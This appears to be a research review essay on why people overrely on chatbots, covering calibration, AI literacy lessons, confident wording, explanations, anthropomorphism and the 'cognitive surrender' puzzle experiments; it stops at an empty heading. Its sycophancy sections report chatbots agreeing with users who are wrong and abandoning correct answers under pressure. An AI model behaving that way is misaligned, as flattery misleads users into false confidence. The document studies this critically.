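Receptivity and calibration are both distinct from overreliance. *Receptivity* is how inclined someone is to use AI. *Calibration* is how closely people's confidence matches how often they, or the chatbot, are right.

Suppose a chatbot answers 20 questions and gets 14 right. Ella accepts all 20 answers and estimates that she has 14 right. Her estimate is correct, but she has accepted six wrong answers, which counts as overreliance if she could have checked them. Farid accepts the 14 right answers, corrects the other six and estimates that he has 16 right. His estimate is four too low, but he hasn't overrelied. They are equally receptive, since both used the chatbot for every question.

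Overconfidence could still lead to overreliance, because someone who thinks he has 17 right has less reason to check than someone who thinks he has 13. Fernandes and colleagues found that people's confidence was only a weak guide to where their mistakes were. In the first study, average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Participants who checked the answers they felt least sure of would have found somewhat more errors than by checking at random, but would have missed many.

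Less evidence links AI literacy to accepting advice, but it is somewhat more encouraging. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who rated their chatbot literacy higher did better when the chatbot was wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite two earlier studies of automated advice with similar findings. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than those "extremely familiar" with it to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation. In a study of AI-based decisions in national security, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with more background knowledge of AI were less prone to both overreliance and underreliance.

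Neither study was about chatbots, and the clinicians' sevenfold difference doesn't by itself show who made better decisions, because following a correct recommendation isn't a mistake. The relationship between AI literacy and trust may not be linear. People who know nothing about AI might avoid its advice, people who know a little might trust it too much, and people who know a lot might have learned its limits. Researchers who test only for a linear trend could miss this pattern and conclude that literacy makes no difference.

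### Confidence in oneself and confidence in the chatbot

People who overestimate their own competence can rely on AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing*, a study of 249 people, found that they tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, cited in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*).

This is what we would expect if people compare their own chance of being right with the AI's. Suppose a woman is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. If she knows this and can't check the answers, she should follow the AI. If she thinks she is right 90% of the time, she will keep her own answers and get 60 questions right out of 100 instead of 80, even though she never accepts a wrong answer from the AI.

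The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments were also overconfident, but their mistake was partly about ChatGPT. After the first study, they estimated that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, when it averaged 13.7. They thought they would have got only 11.6 right without it. Asking people how confident they are in their final answers can't show whether they overrate themselves, which makes them reject advice, or the chatbot, which makes them accept it.

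Self-confidence may also help people if it leads them to think for themselves. Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were more confident in their abilities reported evaluating and steering AI output more actively. These are self-reports, so the confident workers may only have had a higher opinion of how carefully they work. Koch also cites research by Ma and colleagues in which people whose confidence better matched their accuracy relied on AI more sensibly. That suggests helping people judge their own accuracy, which would make some less confident and others more so.

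### A four-minute lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru tested whether teaching AI literacy reduces overreliance in 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommended answers, half of which were wrong.

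| | General introduction | Lesson on AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Followed right advice | 80.9% | 63.2% |

The drop in students' acceptance of right advice was statistically significant, but the drop in their acceptance of wrong advice wasn't. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 25 percentage points to about 14, so the lesson may even have made students worse at telling good advice from bad.

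The experiment, with 36 students, was too small to show that such lessons fail. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong advice to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru argue that the lesson can't have made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because then they would have accepted less wrong advice as well as less correct advice. But the students did accept less wrong advice, and the data can't rule out a similar fall in both rates of acceptance.

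The design also probably exaggerated underreliance. Students who rejected ChatGPT's advice had to choose from the four remaining answers. A student who rejected correct advice because she wanted to solve the puzzle herself first could therefore reach the right answer but be unable to give it. The researchers counted her as having wrongly rejected good advice, although a teacher would want her to work out the answer.

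Rejecting wrong advice didn't help the students much either. Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They needed to be able to solve the puzzles, which a four-minute lesson about ChatGPT couldn't teach them.

Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite two experiments. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In the other, by Chiang and Yin, a brief warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Telling people when an AI is likely to fail, as that warning did, is more useful than telling them that it sometimes fails.

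### Practice with chatbots

Longer lessons with practice also look more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how chatbots fail and practised judging replies and rewriting questions. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

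Pupils who had attended the workshop used 52% of the incomplete questions, compared with 67% among the others. They also used slightly fewer of the good questions (74% compared with 79%), and the analysis couldn't confirm that the workshop had made them more selective. When they used an incomplete question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% among the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

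The groups may also have differed from the start, because Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. More importantly, the workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts with outside sources, and accepting a poor question differs from accepting a false answer. The study is decent evidence that practice can change how pupils use a chatbot for a couple of days, but much weaker evidence about overreliance.

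Asking better questions helps only up to a point. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, examined *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. A lesson on AI literacy and prompt writing improved the chatbot's advice because the chatbot copied users' mistaken rankings less directly, but users' errors still affected its replies. Someone who learns to ask "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" instead of "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?" will probably get better advice but still needs an independent source.

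### What to teach

Telling people that chatbots make mistakes makes them think every answer is less likely to be right. This is useful for people who think a chatbot is never wrong, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check. To decide that, they need to know roughly how a chatbot's accuracy varies between subjects, how much an error could hurt them, and which source they could use to catch it. Patients on warfarin might benefit more from being told to ask a pharmacist before taking any painkiller than from learning how a language model predicts the next word.

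Lessons should include practice judging correct chatbot answers as well as wrong ones. Students who see only ChatGPT's mistakes learn that it is unreliable, but not how often it fails or how well they can spot its errors. They can learn both by judging a realistic mix of answers and then seeing the correct ones. If they also record how confident they are in each judgment, they can see whether they need to trust themselves more or less. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback helped students resist an unreliable assistant, but it did not help them when a usually reliable one made a mistake.

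Asking students whether they feel better informed is a poor way for teachers to judge such a lesson. Puppart and Aru's students said after the lesson that they had a better understanding of how ChatGPT works, and among the French pupils, self-ratings didn't reliably predict behaviour. Teachers can learn more by comparing how many of the chatbot's right and wrong answers students accept. If both numbers fall by the same amount, the lesson has mainly taught students to reject more answers.

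## Fluency, warmth and human likeness

A short lesson won't teach the man with the bad back enough pharmacology to judge the answer about warfarin by its content. Unless he checks it, he has to judge it mostly by its manner. The answer is clear and polite, sounds sure, and might end with a list of links.

Judging other people's knowledge by their fluency is often sensible. A stranger who can talk fluently about drug interactions for five minutes has probably studied them, because it is hard to bluff for that long. A language model's fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a mind behind such language, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

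A cue is useful only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and sounds sure in 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. An answer that sounds sure is right 86% of the time (72 out of 84), and a hesitant one only 50% of the time (8 out of 16), so a user could save effort by checking only the hesitant answers. But if the chatbot sounds sure in 95% of both right and wrong answers, an answer that sounds sure is right 80% of the time, the same as any other, so the tone gives users no reason to be more confident.

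### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can judge a model's accuracy from its wording. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

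The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being right and which users don't normally see. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it would be 0.20 if answers rated 90% likely to be right were right 70% of the time. The *discrimination score* is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the models' ordinary explanations.

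| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: users | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed very little of it to users. In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers calls the difference on the first measure a calibration gap and that on the second a discrimination gap.

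Users' calibration error comes partly from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger trivia sample. A user who expected GPT-4o's usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain why users were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models were much better at this on the same questions.

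The researchers gave 179 of the participants altered explanations that sounded sure, fairly sure or unsure. Each was long, short, or just a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were less confident when the wording expressed doubt and more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. Both scores are low partly because the researchers chose the wording without regard to how sure the model was.

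Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. Users' discrimination scores rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers tuned their definition of a match on the same data, which inflates the result, but for GPT-3.5 the average across all the definitions they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations. Confident wording can therefore be a useful cue if companies tie it to the model's internal probabilities. However, participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. They could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but they had only their own knowledge to replace them with, whereas a user at home could look the answer up.

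### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied features that could in principle help a user check an answer. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and half of the answers were wrong. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

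| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases, although the one for right answers looks larger. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

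Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65% said they would want to ask one, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Explanations may therefore increase overreliance in two ways, by making false answers more convincing and by making people less likely to check them.

The presentation with the least overreliance isn't always the best one. Links alone worked best here, where Theta was right half the time. But if people's rates of agreement stayed the same, they would do better with both links and an explanation whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of questions right with both and 69% with links alone.

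The links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them and 20% for people who had none. Those who opened a link may have been more careful to begin with, and they still kept the wrong answer 63% of the time. Links to less accurate pages would presumably help less.

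Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this experiment a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong, but most people missed or ignored it. The difference in agreement could be due to the questions, though, because there were only three contradictory explanations and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random.

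All of these results come from models that companies have since replaced. People probably still find long, confident answers reassuring, but the gaps may be larger or smaller now, because newer models are more accurate and may express doubt differently. Contradictions as plain as the one about Brazil are probably rarer, which would deprive users of one of the few signs of error they could spot without knowing the subject.

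### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show some of their "thinking" before they answer. The model first generates intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, which influences the final answer and tends to make it more accurate. Users often see only a summary, or labels such as "analysing".

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to chatbots for bad reasons. They ran no experiment and rely on other people's evidence and their own reasoning. The evidence is good on one point, that displayed reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. They also cite medical studies in which explanations gave AI advice more weight without necessarily helping clinicians tell good advice from bad. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis, laypeople who saw explanations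 were more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. Ding and colleagues' paper on citations suggests that supporting material can raise trust even if it is random.

Most of these studies concern explanations of an answer, not reasoning displayed before it. The rest of the case is an argument that step-by-step text looks like a person thinking, so users infer that the chatbot understands the problem and, because they also share the common belief that machines are precise and objective, end up treating it as an authority. This is plausible, and Kim and colleagues offer some support for the first step. Of the 16 people they had think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

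A chatbot that always displays its reasoning will display it before wrong answers too, so the presence of reasoning can't help a user decide which answers to check. The content might help if it includes a doubt or a contradiction, but the user has to read it, and a short summary could leave that part out. Lack and colleagues want to discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. This recommendation goes further than the evidence, which doesn't show how well people would do if they saw the same answers without reasons. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no links got slightly more questions right with explanations than without them.

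### An investment adviser called David

*Cognitive trust* in an adviser, such as a chatbot, is confidence that it is capable and reliable, while *affective trust* is a feeling that it is warm and cares. A person can feel affective trust without cognitive trust, as when a patient is fond of her doctor but doubts the diagnosis.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) measured both kinds of trust in an experiment with 1,256 people, mostly Americans. Each participant asked a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied the adviser's name (David or a bot number), picture (a person or a computer) and style (friendly or machine-like). Participants then rated how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it in each way, and how risky it would be to follow the recommendation.

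The friendly style made the adviser seem slightly more human (4.00 out of 7, compared with 3.71). The photograph may have done so a little, and the name made no difference. None of the three had a significant effect on either kind of trust. But the designs barely changed how human the adviser seemed, which makes this weaker evidence that human likeness doesn't affect trust. Even if seeming human increased trust as much as the correlation between the two suggests, the most human-like design would have raised cognitive trust by only about 0.12 points compared with the most machine-like one. With about 157 people seeing each design, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small.

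The paper's main conclusions therefore come from correlations. People who found the adviser more human-like had more cognitive trust in it (r = 0.39) and more affective trust (r = 0.59). Those with more cognitive trust saw less risk in following its advice. Those with more affective trust didn't, and in some analyses they saw slightly more risk. According to the abstract, human likeness reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust, which doesn't fit these results. Overall, people who found the adviser more human-like saw slightly more risk (r = 0.10).

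The link between human likeness and perceived risk varied with how much people said they knew about finance. Among people who claimed little knowledge, each extra point of human likeness was associated with 0.09 points less perceived risk through cognitive trust. Among people who claimed a lot, the reduction was 0.06 points, and a separate link to 0.16 points more risk outweighed it. Human likeness may therefore reassure novices and put off people who think they know the subject. But the full statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation in perceived risk, and self-rated knowledge may mostly reflect self-confidence. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging language models' answers on it.

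Reani and colleagues also didn't test whether people accept bad advice. Someone who saw little risk in the recommendation may have been right.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

Agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is weak evidence that a belief is right, though people often take agreement as confirmation. Suppose 60% of a user's beliefs are right, and a chatbot agrees with 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 beliefs, it agrees with 57 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance that a belief is right only from 60% to 70%. It disagrees with 3 right beliefs and 16 wrong ones, so the user is wrong 84% of the time when it disagrees. Users of such a chatbot therefore have reason to give its objections much more weight than its approval.

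In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, published in November, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how people respond to chatbots that agree with them to different degrees. They made four chatbots by varying GPT-5.4-mini's instructions. The "objective" one put accuracy before agreement, the baseline had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. Automated tests measured their accuracy on one set of questions without pressure and on another where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. Then 200 Americans each talked with one of the chatbots about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard.

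| Chatbot | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People trusted the objective chatbot less than the baseline (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26) and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Extra sycophancy neither raised nor lowered trust relative to the baseline, even for a chatbot that ended up wrong on more than nine in ten questions under pressure. Participants were discussing opinions and had little chance to see a chatbot abandon a correct fact, so they weren't knowingly choosing falsehood. The objective chatbot's instructions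 changed its tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so its tone may also have lowered trust.

The chatbots had small effects on judgment, and people changed their opinions about equally often with all four. People were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective chatbot than after talking to the baseline, but the overall difference between chatbots fell just short of significance once Naveed and Fain corrected for multiple tests. Losing some confidence on a contested question may be an improvement.

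Sycophancy had larger effects on how people saw their own quarrels. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that after live chats with a sycophantic AI, people were about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI 0.30 points higher on performance trust and 0.31 points higher on moral trust.

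Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this comparison can't establish whether people would have been better off without any AI, because it was with an AI that researchers had instructed not to be sycophantic. Their own experiment included a group with no chatbot. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. They stated which way they were leaning, then either chatted with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o or went straight to a final decision.

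The ordinary chatbots were sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's leaning. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting than without a chatbot. They also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbots to drive people further apart. The chatbots probably had these effects because a biased adviser can still be informative. If 38% of the considerations go against the user's leaning, some will be new to her, and she may discount the flattery because she expects it.

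When the researchers made the chatbots more sycophantic, participants' opinions converged less but still didn't move further apart. Participants also rated the more sycophantic versions as less useful and less enjoyable. The chats lasted about three minutes and covered unfamiliar problems, where people had little pride at stake. Someone who has just argued with his sister may be much more open to flattery.

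Warning users about a chatbot's flattery may not help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

### Human likeness or authority?

Lack and colleagues think people defer to chatbots mainly because they believe the chatbots know more than they do. Many researchers worry that people rely on chatbots too much because chatbots seem human, but Lack and colleagues call human likeness a "vehicle, not a driver" of deference. It makes a chatbot look like something that could have an opinion about a drug, but being human isn't enough to make people defer, since few would let a neighbour calculate a dose.

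The evidence suggests that people rely on chatbots more because they seem authoritative than because they seem warm, though none of it is decisive. Users credited ELIZA, an early chatbot, with understanding them, but few would probably have taken medicine on its advice. In the investment experiment, people saw less risk in the advice if they trusted the adviser's competence, but not if they only liked the adviser. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed advice from GPT-5 more often than advice from humans, and GPT-5 also argued better.

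Overreliance may not require human likeness. The prescribing software that misled its users sent alerts and held no conversations, and the system that misled radiologists only sorted mammograms into categories. Human likeness could still make overreliance worse. Reani and colleagues cite earlier work in which people placed more trust in more human-like chatbots, and their own experiment was too insensitive to rule out such an effect.

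The authority explanation can also easily become circular. If the only evidence that people see a chatbot as an authority is that they defer to it, its perceived authority can't explain why they defer. To avoid this, researchers would have to ask people how much they think the chatbot knows before showing them its advice, but Reani and colleagues measured trust only afterwards. Seeing a chatbot as an authority can be reasonable, because on many subjects a leading model does know more than the person asking. Lack and colleagues describe the mistake the man would make if he trusted the answer about warfarin because the recipes were good.

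If human likeness is the main cause of overreliance, companies could reduce it by removing the chatbot's name and friendly chat. If the main cause is authority, this could backfire, because people tend to think of machines as objective and a flat, technical style can look more professional. The man might be more willing to take ibuprofen after reading two terse lines from something that looks like a drug database than after a chatbot says it hopes his back feels better soon.

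## Prior trust, thinking style and effort

Two people can react differently to the same words from a chatbot, and the chatbot's manner can't explain the difference. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was plainer, but whether they checked still depended mostly on the person. After reading the same two paragraphs about ibuprofen, the man with the bad back might take the pill while his sister checks the leaflet in the box.

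Psychologists have looked for the cause of overreliance in three traits. *Prior trust* is how much people trust AI before they see an answer. *Need for cognition* is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Enjoying effortful thinking and being good at it don't always go together.

### Seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers

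Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured all three traits in experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but the total would then be $1.20, so the correct answer is 5 cents. The researchers reworded the puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

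In Study 1, a group of 121 people worked alone, while another 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

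People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of those it got wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

These puzzles suit the study of overreliance because participants could catch an error with simple arithmetic. Most people who accepted a wrong answer could have avoided the mistake, unlike participants in experiments that ask obscure trivia and give them no way to look anything up.

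However, the 79.8% overstates the chatbot's harm. For every 100 puzzles it got wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42, yet they solved only about 14 fewer than people who worked alone. If the chatbot had no effect on the puzzles where people ignored or rejected it, it caused only about 14 of those 42 wrong answers. People would have gotten the other 28 or so wrong anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people working alone.

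### Who followed the wrong answers

The table shows odds ratios from Study 1 for a person who scores one standard deviation higher on each trait.

| One standard deviation higher on | Consulting the chatbot | Following its wrong answers | Solving the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |
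| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |

If a typical user follows 80% of wrong answers, someone one standard deviation more trusting would follow about 93% (odds ratio 3.47), and someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence would follow about 48% (odds ratio 0.23). These conversions are rough, but both differences are large.

The result for trust has the same serious weakness as the one in *The Decision to Verify*, because participants rated their trust in AI only after the puzzles. Their trust may have fallen because they caught errors or risen because they copied answers. The problem is worse in Study 3, where some participants learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The agreement between the two papers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Asking people about trust a week beforehand would have been better.

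Trust can also help users as well as make them vulnerable. When Shaw and Nave combined their studies, more trusting people had a wider gap in accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Whether a trusting user does better overall therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right.

Fluid intelligence probably protects people in a more useful way, because someone who can solve the puzzle can see when the chatbot's answer is wrong. In Study 2, people with higher fluid intelligence scores were no less likely to follow the chatbot (odds ratio 1.09), but that analysis appears to combine right and wrong answers. If these people followed more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two effects could cancel out.

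The evidence on need for cognition is mixed. In Study 1, people who enjoy thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, they weren't reliably less likely to follow it, so their better scores may come from solving more puzzles without help rather than from recognizing bad advice. But the estimate was imprecise (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51), so Study 1 can't rule out a strong protective effect. In the combined data, people with a higher need for cognition had about half the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle (odds ratio 0.46).

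Study 1 also measured *need for closure*, a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People who scored higher were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11), but this result was only just significant (p = 0.036) and was one of many tests.

Direct replications of these experiments are hard to find. The closest independent evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, whose advisers argued for assigned answers. Across their first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt an answer that the adviser argued for. Of the ten subscales in their questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, only need for cognition had a statistically significant association after correction for multiple tests. That association was with changes in confidence, and the one with changes of answer narrowly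 missed significance (p = 0.054). People who claimed more knowledge of physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start but were no better at resisting the adviser.

The 4-point effect is small compared with the effect of feedback in the same experiments, but it agrees with earlier research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Ibrahim and colleagues cite that research as evidence that people with a low need for cognition are more likely to overrely.

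### Time pressure, money and feedback

If overreliance comes from a lack of thought, rushing people should make it worse and rewarding accuracy should reduce it. In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, they offered some of 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. Everyone in both studies could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which measured how well they did alone.

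| | Solved alone | Solved when chatbot was right | Solved when chatbot was wrong | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | – | – | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | – | – | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

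Time pressure made people much worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. The combined analysis found that it tripled the odds of "surrender" (odds ratio 3.19), but those odds compare following a wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle. The odds rose because time pressure cut the share of people who rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle from about 18% to 6%, as more of those who rejected it failed to find the right one.

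The abstract also overstates how far an accurate chatbot "buffered" the effect of time pressure. In the combined data, accuracy was higher when the chatbot had the right answer than when people worked alone, but time pressure lowered it by 13.5 percentage points in both cases. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell less, from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, but these people had chosen to use it and may have differed from the others in other ways.

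Money and feedback together worked better. People followed far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones, so the gap between the two rates grew from about 8 percentage points to about 35. They became better at telling good advice from bad, which few of the AI literacy lessons achieved. The study can't separate the effects of money and feedback, but both may have contributed. Money alone made people somewhat more careful in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, and feedback alone helped the students who talked to an assistant that was always wrong.

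Yet wrong answers still did a lot of harm. With money and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles alone but only 45.5% when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 19 points, compared with about 12 points without money and feedback. The increase could be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. Motivated people resisted more bad advice, but they were also more likely to have solved the puzzle without any advice.

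People may also have learned from the feedback that the first answer that came to mind was usually wrong. This would help with all seven puzzles but hardly at all with ordinary questions to a chatbot, where nobody tells them whether the answer is right.

### Was it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed *cognitive surrender*. Access to a chatbot can improve people's accuracy even if they follow most of its wrong answers, although the term makes relying on it sound like a mistake.

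Let p be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. If people behaved as they did in Study 1, they would solve 71.0% of those puzzles and 31.5% of the rest, so their overall accuracy would be 31.5 + 39.5p per cent. This equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone when

31.5 + 39.5p = 45.8, or p ≈ 0.36.

Access would therefore help on average once the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Even in Study 1, where the chatbot was made to err on about half of the puzzles, people with access solved about 51%, more than people without it. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, they would solve about 69%. This is far more than they would solve alone, but 26 points below the chatbot itself, because people consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. Most of their errors with such a chatbot would come from using it too little.

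People who think harder need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from it, because a poor one is more likely to lead them away from an answer they would have worked out themselves. By the same calculation with the figures from Study 3, the chatbot had to be right about 31% of the time to help people given neither money nor feedback, and about 53% of the time to help those given both.

These calculations assume that people would treat a better chatbot in the same way, which is unlikely. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who got feedback were far more likely to accept a wrong answer from an assistant that had always been right than from one that had always been wrong. The calculations also count every error equally, although for someone on warfarin, one wrong answer about painkillers can outweigh many right answers about puzzles.

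Shaw and Nave accept part of this argument. They write that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be optimal. They use "surrender" to mean reaching an answer with little scrutiny, whether or not the answer is good.

However, their data show what people answered, not how much they thought. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers count following it as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and then solving the puzzle as "cognitive offloading" (19.7%). A participant who followed the wrong answer may have copied it without thinking, already thought of "10 cents" and asked the chatbot to confirm it, or read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Only the first is surrender by the researchers' own definition. "Offloading" is also an odd name for the other group, since they worked out the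 answer themselves.

The experiments also offer little support for the larger theory that AI is a "System 3" alongside the fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 1 and System 2. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the theory holds that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as the other two. But people might have followed the same wrong answers from a confident tutor or a printed answer key. The experiments did not make that comparison, so their results fit the older, simpler idea that people take advice from sources they think are good.

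### Copying before reading

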